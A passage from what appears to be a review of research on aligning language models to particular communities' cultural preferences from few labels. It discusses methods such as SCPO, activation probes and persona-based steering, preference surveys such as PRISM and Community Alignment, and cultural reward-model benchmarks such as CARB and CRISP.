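Nearly every pair in CARE concerns culture, whereas in ordinary preference data, most of a Chilean's choices are ones a Canadian would make too. Oh and colleagues tried to pick out the choices that differ. They used data from PRISM, in which people in many countries talked with several models in English and rated the answers. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), relies on what they call the global model, a reward model trained on broad preference data.

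The method has two steps. For each pair, write $r_g$ for the global model's score, $y_w$ for the response that the local participant preferred and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The first step filters the data. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability that the global model would make the same choice as the participant, and drops the pair if this probability is above a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.5, only disagreements remain. The second step gives each remaining pair a weight in the training loss:

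$$W = \min\!\big(e^{(r_g(x,y_w)-r_g(x,y_l))/\beta},\,1\big).$$

The number $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With $\beta$ at 1, a pair keeps 74% of its weight if the global model prefers the rejected response by 0.3 points, and 5% if it prefers it by 3 points. SCPO thus searches for disagreements and gives the mildest ones the most weight.

Oh and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada) and tested it on the choices of held-out participants from the same country. They reported accuracy on all test pairs and on the pairs where the participant and the global model disagreed. The table below shows the two averages. The global model agreed with about 59% of the choices, so roughly 41% of the pairs are disagreements. The last column gives accuracy on the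 pairs where they agreed, estimated from these figures.

| Training | All pairs (%) | Disagreements (%) | Agreements (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1 | 27.4 | 87 |
| Filtering only | 46.9 | 63.0 | 35 |
| Weighting only | 61.1 | 18.2 | 92 |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7 | 40.6 | 78 |
| The same, with adjusted settings | 63.4 | 28.7 | 88 |

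Out of every 100 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning corrected about 11 of the global model's errors but introduced about 8 new ones, so the net improvement was modest.

Filtering and weighting together did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. Oh and colleagues then adjusted the settings, which raised overall accuracy by another 0.7 points but lowered accuracy on the disagreements by 12 points. This removed almost all of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on those pairs. A developer who chose the settings by overall accuracy, as is normal, would cause the same loss without noticing it.

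Oh and colleagues accept this trade. They write that "higher is not necessarily better" on the disagreements, because a very high score may come from a biased model that has adopted a country's most extreme choices and lost the preferences that the country shares with others. The filtered-only model shows this danger. It got 63% of the disagreements right but, by the estimate above, only 35% of the agreements, which is worse than guessing. It had partly learned to choose the opposite of whatever the global model preferred.

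They also argue that the more strongly a label contradicts the global model, the more likely it is to be a mistake. Some of the most divergent responses in their data support this. One answers a question about how many slices a cheesecake makes, then switches to computer code.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif) reports that annotators of HH-RLHF, a widely used English preference dataset, agree with each other only about 63% of the time, so they differ on about 37% of pairs without any difference in nationality. The datasets are not really comparable, but this also suggests that a disagreement rate of 41% between a country's participants and a global model need not involve much culture.

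SCPO's weights depend only on the size of a disagreement, so a custom that reverses the usual advice gets little weight. If the global model strongly prefers a bouquet of seven roses to one of six, a Romanian's choice of six for a funeral gets about as little weight as the cheesecake with code. Oh and colleagues observe that the pairs with high weights tend to involve tone, style or depth of explanation. SCPO may therefore suit a community that wants a slightly different tone, but it seems a poor way to learn the customs that outsiders are most likely to get wrong.

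Some of Oh and colleagues' results support the objection. New Zealand's reward model did best with the mildest weighting they tried, and they suggest that down-weighting may have removed useful information there. One of the highly divergent responses they list bluntly describes the National party as a party for white middle-aged people, which they classify as an unwarranted opinion. The party is probably New Zealand's, so this may be a local preference that a global model can't assess well.

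A large disagreement can also come from an error by the global model. In one example, an elderly Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese. The participant preferred an encouraging answer to one in which the model wrote as if it were a 58-year-old learner. The global model scored the second answer more than 6 points higher. SCPO would give this pair a weight of about 0.002, although the participant was clearly right, for reasons unrelated to Canada.

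Choices by several people from the same country between the same answers would help to distinguish these cases, but PRISM participants rated answers in their own conversations. Oh and colleagues therefore say that their disagreement pairs should not be treated as authentic cultural values, which would take ethnographic work to establish.

The gains also depend on the global model. With Tülu 3, which is larger and more recent, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%, and the best version of SCPO reached 63.0%. All the data are in English, so the results are limited evidence about Spanish speakers in Chile or Hebrew speakers in Israel.

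### Stretching 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif (August 2026) start instead from unlabelled pairs of responses, which are easy to get because a model can generate them. If a few hundred real labels were enough to train a simple labeller, it could label the remaining pairs.

When a language model reads a response, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. Galatolo and Beloucif take the activations $h$ at the last token of the response, from layers just past the middle of the model. They then train a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is:

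$$f(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Training finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that give preferred responses high scores and rejected ones low scores. The probe then scores both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Ordinary preference tuning then uses these labels.

With 500 labels, the probe was correct on about 75% to 80% of pairs from the standard dataset Nectar and about 58% to 62% of pairs from HH-RLHF. The second figure is close to the rate at which annotators agree with one another, 63%. But at 60% accuracy, 20,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong. The approach works only if those errors are scattered enough to cancel out in training, because training will reinforce errors that all concern one kind of question.

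Galatolo and Beloucif's most interesting finding for community-specific alignment came from PRISM, whose conversations they grouped by the participants' location and age. In models that had only been pretrained, the activations of preferred and rejected responses had clearly different centres. In the standard aligned versions of the same models, the difference was much smaller or had vanished. On the usual English preference datasets, by contrast, alignment made the separation sharper. They infer that models aligned to one population's preferences become unfit to judge for another. If so, a developer should adapt a model to a small community before general alignment, or at least start from an earlier version.

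There is less evidence for this than for the paper's other claims. The published illustration uses a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the statistical tests of separation cover only the standard datasets. A shrinking distance between two centres also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since it may have moved to a direction that the average doesn't show.

Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe at 500 labels and compared it with direct training on increasing numbers of labels. When both methods used 500, the probe-trained version won more comparisons than the directly trained one for four of five models. In the best case it won 47% and lost 29%, with the rest tied. Direct training caught up at somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, and beyond that it is the simpler choice. The probe's benefit began to grow only after about 100 labels and levelled off around 500, so a community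 with 100 labelled pairs would be at the bottom of the useful range.

These numbers all come from HH-RLHF, which measures general helpfulness and harmlessness, with a model as the judge. For a cultural test, Galatolo and Beloucif chose the PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained the probe on 500 of this group's labels and used it to label about 27,000 pairs. Because a model judge would have its own biases, they used a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the tuned model's answers were to answers the group had preferred. In six of eight cases, models trained on the probe's labels were closer to the preferred answers than models trained on all of the group's own labels, by up to 29%.

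This measure is too coarse to capture local differences. Two condolence messages that differ only in "six roses" and "seven roses" would have almost the same numbers. The young people of an entire continent are also not a community in any useful sense. Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge that the communities could not evaluate the results because the researchers had no access to the original annotators. They also warn that if the first 500 labels come from the most accessible or vocal members of a community, the probe will apply those members' preferences to the whole training set.

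### Fifty comments and a steering vector

*Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025) needs an even smaller sample, 50 examples, and doesn't train the model. It gives the model each input with and without a comment that expresses somebody's perspective, and records how the comment changes the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a larger set of more distinct features, makes this change easier to isolate. The average change over the 50 examples is a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations for a new input should push the model towards the same perspective, even without a comment.

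They tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey answers from many countries, and on two legal tasks, detecting hate speech and harmful misinformation. On the survey questions, steering brought the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model closer to the real distribution, reducing a distance measure from 0.345 to 0.291. But the comments on these questions were synthetic, so the model wasn't learning from perspectives that respondents had expressed. Results were uneven on the legal tasks, whose data lawyers had annotated. On hate speech, the main accuracy score rose from 15 to 30 out of 100 for Llama but fell from 37 to 21 for Gemma. Luo and colleagues conclude that steering reduced some false alarms without improving the model's understanding of the task. Steering can quickly shift a model's tendencies, but steering with 50 comments can't teach the model a rule it has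 not already learned.

### Posts that a community already accepts

Some communities can't easily supply labels. For example, ranking distressing messages could harm members of an eating-disorder support group. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) try to learn from what such groups already post and tolerate. They assume that messages that fit a group's norms survive moderation and attract replies, so the accepted messages come to resemble one another.

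Their method turns every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier contexts and looks at the responses $x_j$ that they received. A candidate response $x$ then gets a score that rises with its closeness to those responses:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} K(x, x_j),$$

where $k$ is 150 and $K$ is near 1 for similar messages and near 0 for very different ones. Of two candidates, the one with the higher score counts as preferred, and DPO runs as usual.

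On seven Reddit forums where votes show the real preference, this score picked the more popular of two answers 57% to 72% of the time. A reward model trained on labelled preferences did so 65% to 80% of the time. The method was more accurate where the votes were more one-sided. In five of the seven forums, 250 pairs or fewer brought it within 5% of its best accuracy, which is encouraging for small communities.

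The pool of messages in that test included both the more and the less popular answers, so the score measured how typical an answer was for the forum, and typical answers tended to win. This may be desirable for ordinary conventions. Replies about funerals on a Romanian forum would probably mention an even number of flowers often enough for the method to pick up the convention without any labels. A member with a minority view would fare worse, since an unusual answer gets a low score however good it is.

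Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to eating-disorder support groups on three platforms and to Russian-language groups on the network VK that document a war. Model judges rated responses produced with the method above those of a model trained directly on the same posts in 54% to 58% of comparisons, and above those of the untuned model in 72% to 81%. Three experts per community checked 200 examples, and the model judges agreed with the majority of experts 78% of the time. The experts were clinical and other subject experts, not members of the groups.

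Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance isn't endorsement. It reflects the behaviour of active members, moderators and others with power in the group, but not the views of people who left because they disliked its norms. An eating-disorder group might also tolerate advice that makes its members more ill, and the method would learn that advice as well as sympathy. Gerard and Volkova recommend the method only for stable communities whose values suit the purpose, and suggest treating it as a tool for analysis unless the community has consented and can object.

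### Simulated people in place of local labels

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses no local labels. Its method, DISCA, describes a country through four prompts in the country's own language. Three portray a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and the fourth portrays the country as a whole, all based on statistics from the World Values Survey. For a question with two possible answers, the model's preference under each persona is a number $\delta_i$, positive for one answer and negative for the other. DISCA moves the model from its own preference towards the average of the four. It also pulls each decision towards the average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

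The main test used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Dao-Sy and colleagues measured the distance between a model's preferences on six attributes, such as age and the number of lives, and those of participants from each of 20 countries. DISCA reduced this distance by 10% to 24% for six of seven models and by 3% for the smallest. For Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346. Giving the model a paragraph describing the country's values lowered it only to 0.452.

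They then tested the method with the wrong country's profile, a check that every study of cultural alignment could use. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DISCA as a whole had reduced the distance by roughly 0.07 to 0.09. Replacing a country's profile with a random one, or with the most different one available, shrank that reduction by only 0.001 to 0.003. On a 14-billion-parameter version, it shrank by about 0.02. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which country the personas came from, partly because averaging over any four people makes decisions less extreme, which lowers the measured distance.

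The same check would make the other results easier to interpret. If a reward model tuned on Canadian choices predicted Chilean choices as well as one tuned on Chilean choices, SCPO's improvement in Chile would owe little to learning specifically Chilean preferences. Guo and colleagues came closest to this check with their foreign-culture pairs.

Dao-Sy and colleagues write that "personas are statistical aggregates, not people", and that a majority's preference isn't necessarily the right basis for a decision. The survey covers about 66 countries and territories, so the method also can't work for a smaller community unless somebody has surveyed it.

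### Language, prompts and judges

The table compares the six designs on the points that matter most for a particular community.

| Study | Source of the preferences | Language | Source of the prompts | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Nine native speakers | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | Native speakers and earlier datasets, some translated | GPT-4o, using reference answers written by people |
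| Oh and colleagues | Participants in seven countries | English | The participants | Choices of other participants from the same country |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Standard datasets and PRISM | English in the tuning experiments | Annotators and participants | A model judge; similarity to preferred answers |
| Luo and colleagues | Lawyers; synthetic comments | English | Legal datasets and opinion surveys | Lawyers' labels; survey answers |
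| Gerard and Volkova | Posts that groups accepted | English, Russian | The groups' own posts | Model judges, checked by outside experts |
| Dao-Sy and colleagues | Survey statistics | Each country's own language | Researchers | Decisions of Moral Machine participants |

Oh and colleagues used people's own prompts and tested against their own choices, but in a language that many Chileans, Mexicans and Israelis don't use at home. They also tested only the scores from reward models and did not use those models to produce new answers. Guo and colleagues worked in the communities' own languages, with questions that native speakers had written or selected, but used GPT-4o for the final scoring. Gerard and Volkova came closest to matching both a community's language and its prompts, because they used what members had written to one another, but their judges were models and outside experts. None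 of the six studies reports asking community members to choose between the adapted and original models' answers to their own questions in their own language.

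## Surveys of what people in different countries prefer

To make a model respect local differences, a developer needs to know where they occur, how large they are, and whether the community agrees about them. The tuning experiments could not establish this because most had one person's label for each comparison. Surveys reach more people and can ask them all the same question. Two large projects have asked people in several countries to judge chatbot responses, and the later one used the same prompts in every country.

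### PRISM: 1,500 people, almost entirely in English

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe how they collected the data that Oh and colleagues later used for their seven national reward models. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person filled in a questionnaire and was then asked to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

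The participants were born in 75 countries, but 42% were born in the United States or Britain, the only countries with samples matched to the census. About 65% were white and 59% had a university degree. Nearly everyone in the Middle Eastern group came from Israel. Seven participants were born in Romania, and none lived there.

PRISM's participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of its text is in English. It therefore can't show how a Chilean would rate an answer in Spanish, or what Chileans who speak no English prefer. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about their data and call for collecting more in other languages.

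Within these limits, people disagreed a lot in ways that nationality does not explain. People who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers. Among Americans, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time if it were shown with three others picked at random.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the British and American samples, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how the whole sample had rated it. Smaller groups more often picked a model that others liked less. Groups made up only of white Americans chose models that did well on average, but non-white participants were worse off with them. A developer with 100 local labels faces both problems and can't detect the second from average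 ratings.

### The same prompts in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) reports a much larger survey. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four short responses to each.

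Most of the responses varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy and tolerance. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote all the responses. For each prompt, the researchers picked three by hand, one from each end of a scale and one balanced, and added Llama's default answer. Professionals translated everything into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

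Zhang and colleagues scored each person by counting a secular-rational choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, then taking the average. They did the same for self-expression and survival. In all five countries the scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely, with a substantial share of people towards each of the four corners. The five distributions looked much alike, even though the two scales explain a good deal of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey. Perhaps this is because people's views on topics such as God or national pride rarely affect what they want from a response such as a packing list.

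Some of the spread within countries is probably due to chance. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, and the main analysis excluded every prompt on which the person chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves roughly three choices per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who made three choices at random would score at most one third or at least two thirds 74% of the time, and would then appear to have definite values.

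The clearest national difference in the survey may be how often people chose the default answer. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. It seems to suit Americans best, although the survey doesn't show whether the others chose it less often because of its values, its style or the translation.

### Models that answer alike

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced response that people had seen. In English, nearly every model scored high on both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on each scale.

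This figure is rough. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced response counted as fully secular, so the models' scores exaggerate their distance from the middle. Leaving out the default answers, which mostly expressed self-expression values, also removed many of the choices that agreed with the models. But the models' similarity to one another does not depend on how people scored.

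In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce an essay on Wikipedia's importance, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but in Hindi it stressed that free information removes economic barriers and saves time. Changing the language can therefore change the values in a response, even when no local preferences have been collected. This doesn't show that the Hindi answers suit Hindi speakers better. Indian participants' scores were spread much like everyone else's, so a general move towards tradition would please some of them and annoy others.

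### Preferences that nobody can express

The models' similarity matters for training because models also write the responses that annotators choose from. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. If the model offers only secular replies, a religious annotator still has to choose one. The label might show that the annotator preferred a warmer or shorter reply, but it can't show that they wanted a religious one, and collecting more such labels from religious annotators would not change this.

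Researchers usually produce candidate responses by running a model several times and letting its randomness vary the wording. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four responses immediately agreed to chat and asked what was on the user's mind. On average across the models, a set of four responses included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values.

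To remedy this, they have the model write all four responses together and tell it that the responses should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o's four responses were now an offer to chat as a needed break, an offer to talk about the task, a suggestion to work for just five minutes, and a defence of slowing down. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

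Few-sample adaptation depends heavily on this variety. In the earlier worked example, about five of 100 random comparisons concerned mourning. If the same rates applied to those five prompts, the usual method would offer a traditional response on fewer than one of them on average, and the diverse method on three.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the change affects learning by pairing the opening prompts from PRISM with three different sets of responses. GPT-4o labelled every set according to one chosen value, then judged how often the tuned model expressed that value more than the original did. The table gives these win rates (%) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO.

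| Value to be learned | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |

When the responses were sampled from one model in the ordinary way, training towards traditional values achieved nothing. Using 21 models helped a little, and asking a single model for responses with diverse values helped much more. The judge made some mistakes, but it applied the same standard to all three sets of responses, so the comparison fairly tests whether a model can learn that standard from each set.

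The training set had about 4,900 prompts with three pairs from each, so the experiment doesn't show what effect training on 100 pairs would have. A variant with no training and ten preferred responses in the prompt reached only 43% to 54% for three of the four values, even with the diverse responses.

The method also depends on what the model treats as a difference in values. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about traditional values but rarely express them unprompted. A model may not have learned about a local custom, however. If asked for four diverse replies about funeral flowers, it might produce a religious, a practical, a thrifty and an environmentally friendly one, all recommending seven roses. Someone who knew the custom would have to write the missing response. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe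 a better answer if none of the options suited them, but they used the results to choose the value scales for the main survey.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators first judged responses to prepared prompts and then wrote their own prompts. They usually completed 26 conversations each. The instructions told them to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which avoids the problem of raters applying somebody else's rubric.

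Two features are particularly useful for studying communities. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a researcher can see whether annotators agreed, whereas each conversation in PRISM has only one rater. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which helps distinguish a preference for a religious message from a preference for a shorter one.

The annotators are less representative than the people in the survey. They had to read the task instructions and write explanations in English, so people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese could not take part. In India, 69% of annotators were men and about 82% had completed a degree or other post-secondary course. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Zhang and colleagues provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education.

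Some later studies do not use the dataset's main advantage over PRISM. *MixDPO* (2026), which tests a training method for varied preferences, uses only the English comparisons. *PALMs* (2026) trains one model per country, but first uses a language model to translate the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian data into English so that differences in language do not affect the comparison between countries. This reason is sound, but the translation also removes preferences about polite forms of address, as it did in Okapi.

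### One shared answer or several

Even when ten people have judged the same prompt, an average can't show whether they share a view. Anthropologists introduced cultural consensus theory in the 1980s to deal with this problem. Researchers using it don't know the right answer to a question, and infer from the pattern of agreement whether the group has one. Pothugunta and Lalor's earlier figures on religion and science come from this technique.

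The calculation enters the correlation between every two people's answers in a table, the agreement matrix. An eigendecomposition then splits this table into separate patterns, each with a number $\lambda$ for its strength. The share that the strongest pattern explains is

$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_N}.$$

Suppose four Romanians answer a list of questions about funerals. If the correlation between any two people's answers is 0.6, the strengths of the patterns in their answers are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The first pattern explains 70% of the variation and the others explain 10% each, so the four probably share a view. Now suppose that two of them are Orthodox and two are Baptist, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and none between the pairs. The strengths become 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Two patterns now explain 45% each, which suggests two separate views.

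The theory also gives each person a "competence" score for how closely they follow the strongest pattern of agreement, so a well-informed dissenter scores low. The estimated group answer is an average weighted toward people with high scores.

Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign when they calculate this score, which could hide a sharp division. If the Baptists' answers ran opposite to the Orthodox ones, with a correlation of −0.8 between the pairs, a single pattern would explain 85% of the variation, and all four people would count as equally competent members of one culture. Anyone applying the method to a divided community should check whether some members follow the pattern in reverse.

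Pothugunta and Lalor used 146 questions from the World Values Survey in 12 subject areas. They analysed people and models separately, then compared the two groups' consensus answers and how strongly the members of each group agreed. On corruption, the models' consensus matched the people's on 80% of questions in the more ethnically diverse countries and 88% in the less diverse ones. The models agreed with one another more than people did on both corruption and religion. On social values, norms and stereotypes, the area closest to everyday manners, the match was only about 60% in both groups of countries.

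The models showed less agreement than people on the well-being questions, which are about whether a family has recently gone without food, medicine or shelter. In the less diverse countries, which included Japan and Germany, the strongest pattern explained 30 percentage points less of the variation among models than among people. A shared pattern of answers to these questions mostly reflects living conditions, so the result has little to do with norms.

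A small community could use the same calculation before training a model. Ten members could each judge the same ten comparisons instead of dividing 100 different ones among themselves. The result would be rough and cover few topics, but it could show whether the members agree on funeral customs or hold two different views that a developer would be averaging.

### Stated values and choices in use

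How much countries differ depends heavily on what a survey asks. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object in *PLURAL* that PRISM and Community Alignment mostly record preferences between generic responses and don't isolate the cultural values behind them. They start from the Integrated Values Survey, which includes interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. A simple classifier using the answers of 100 people from each of five countries identified a person's country 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

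Zhang and colleagues found hardly any difference between countries on their two scales, but this is compatible with the classifier's result. The classifier could use every question in a survey about religion, family and politics, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between replies to everyday requests. A random sample of chatbot prompts may therefore reveal few local differences even where people's values differ widely. Questions about marriage, child-rearing or mourning would be more likely to reveal them.

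Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn each person's survey answers into dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected response, producing about 500,000 dilemmas for 20 countries. They then tuned a model for each of five countries and asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which responses were more typical of values commonly held there. The evaluators favoured the tuned models' responses. This shows that people can recognise a national profile in a model's answers, at least on the prompts the researchers selected, where the models differed most. But a Brazilian may find an answer typical of Brazil and still prefer a different one. The training data are also all in English.

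People's stated values may not reliably predict their choices. Before the PRISM conversations, participants rated how important it was to them that a model be, for example, factual, creative or in line with their values. Afterwards they rated how much such qualities had mattered in their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related, though Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may be partly responsible.

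Surveys also don't show how people judge a model that they are using for something that matters to them. Zhang and colleagues had participants read replies of two or three sentences to somebody else's prompt, and they acknowledge that people might apply other criteria to their own prompts. For example, a person who is not in mourning may choose the condolence that seems proper, while a widow may want the one that helps her get through the evening. Voting sites come closer to real use because visitors ask their own questions in their own language, but it is hard to link their votes to a community without knowing who voted. Termignon and colleagues are considering asking users of the French site optional questions about themselves. They also aim for tens of thousands of votes in each new language, which a small community is unlikely to produce.

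Surveys also record what people think at first, on their own. Kirk and colleagues note that people may reach a different result when they discuss a question as a group than when they answer separately. A survey could show that 70% of a community would tell the young woman in the earlier example to obey her parents, but not how many would still say so after an evening's discussion with women who had been given the same advice.

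## Whether the standard metrics can detect cultural fit

After training a model on a good sample of a community's preferences, a developer would normally check whether the model learned them by computing a win rate or a reward accuracy. Both are averages over many prompts, and a win rate also depends on a judge, which may have learned its standard from the same rankings as the model. Researchers have therefore built direct tests of cultural fit.

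### Reward models and documented customs

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CARB, a test with 8,576 prompts in ten languages. It covers values, safety, language (mainly idioms), and common knowledge about a culture. Each prompt comes with four responses, and a reward model succeeds if it gives the best one the highest score, so guessing yields 25% accuracy.

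For each set of responses in CARB, a strong model wrote the best one from a correct reference text about the culture and the other three from deliberately mismatched references. Annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed more than 80% of the time. CARB therefore measures whether a reward model recognises documented facts about a culture, which is useful but different from knowing what its people prefer.

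Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model, scored 72.6% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items and 90.1% on the same languages in M-RewardBench, a general test translated from English. The difference in format alone could explain nearly all of this gap, because the general test has only two responses per prompt, while these items have four. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four responses about 73% of the time if its errors were independent ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$).

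How the models rank is better evidence that the two tests measure different things. GPT-4o scored almost as high as Skywork on the cultural test (72.3%), although it was ten points behind on the general one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a language model, then tested the trained models on questions about many cultures. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the trained models' scores, while scores on the general test explained less than 10%. A developer choosing a reward model for work across cultures would learn little from the general test.

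Another experiment tested what the scores respond to. The researchers altered the responses in 300 items about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture in four ways: changing the central cultural fact but keeping the culture's name, removing the name, translating the response into a different language, and rephrasing it. In the funeral example, the first alteration would change six roses to seven but still mention Romania, and the second would only delete "Romanian". For the reward models that did best on CARB, scores changed a lot when the fact changed and little under the other alterations. Weaker models showed the reverse pattern, so a language model trained with one of them might learn to mention Romania often while still recommending the wrong number of roses.

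Values were the hardest of the four areas. The values prompts come from the World Values Survey, whose questions have no single correct answer for a whole country. Any test that marks one response as best treats a common opinion as the country's opinion, so a low score may partly reflect real disagreement among people there.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also trained reward models to write down culturally relevant criteria before choosing a response. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.8%, compared with 62.6% for the model they started from. Most of the improvement may come from the training data, which included CARE. When they retrained a rival 7-billion-parameter method on the same data, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%.

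### Polite answers that break a norm

CARB's prompts often make it obvious that they are about a culture. In everyday use, people describe a situation and leave the norm unstated. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for such cases. It takes about 1,600 norms from existing tests and uses language models to turn them into scenarios that contain clues to the norm without stating it. The scenarios cover 19 cultural groups, nearly all of them nations.

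They then generated responses of varying quality, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the written norm and had it rate each response from 1 to 5, and trained two small reward models on pairs of the rated responses. To test a reward model, they had a language model write 16 responses to each scenario and kept the one with the highest reward. The table gives the average quality of the chosen responses on their own test, NormCompass, and on CultureForest, which has a separate scoring procedure.

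| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, small | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, larger | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| QRM | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

The smaller CRISP model did better than a general reward model more than 100 times its size. On CultureForest, choosing with any of the seven general reward models in the study was slightly worse than choosing at random. The CRISP models' gains are modest, and the gains on NormCompass are partly circular because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied both the training labels and the test scores. This is less of a problem for the CultureForest results.

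A smaller experiment suggests why general reward models fail. For each scenario, the researchers prepared three responses of similar length and fluency: one that followed the norm, a generic one that left out the decisive action, and one that broke the norm politely. The models could usually tell the norm-following response from the generic one, but were much less reliable at telling it from the polite violation. In one scenario, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell present. The norm is to open it in front of them, but general reward models preferred a response that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private.

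Such mistakes can grow during training. When Yuan and colleagues used the Skywork model in the table to train a 4-billion-parameter language model, the language model's score rose from 3.27 to 3.52 on NormCompass but fell from 56 to 24 on CultureForest. A developer who looked only at NormCompass would have reported an improvement. The drop on CultureForest may not be entirely cultural, since Yuan and colleagues attribute a much smaller drop in one of their own runs to malformed output.

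CRISP shows that a small reward model can learn written norms. But it needed about 3,500 training scenarios, and the norms came from collections that treat each country as one culture. A community within a country, such as a Baptist village in Romania, would first have to write down its own norms.

### Survey questions put to models

Another common approach is to give a model questions from an opinion survey and check which country's answers its own most resemble. This takes few resources and needs no judge, but it works only if the model's answers depend on the content of the questions and not on how the researcher presents them.

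In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this approach, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other large models of the time. To test the first assumption, stability, they gave the models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

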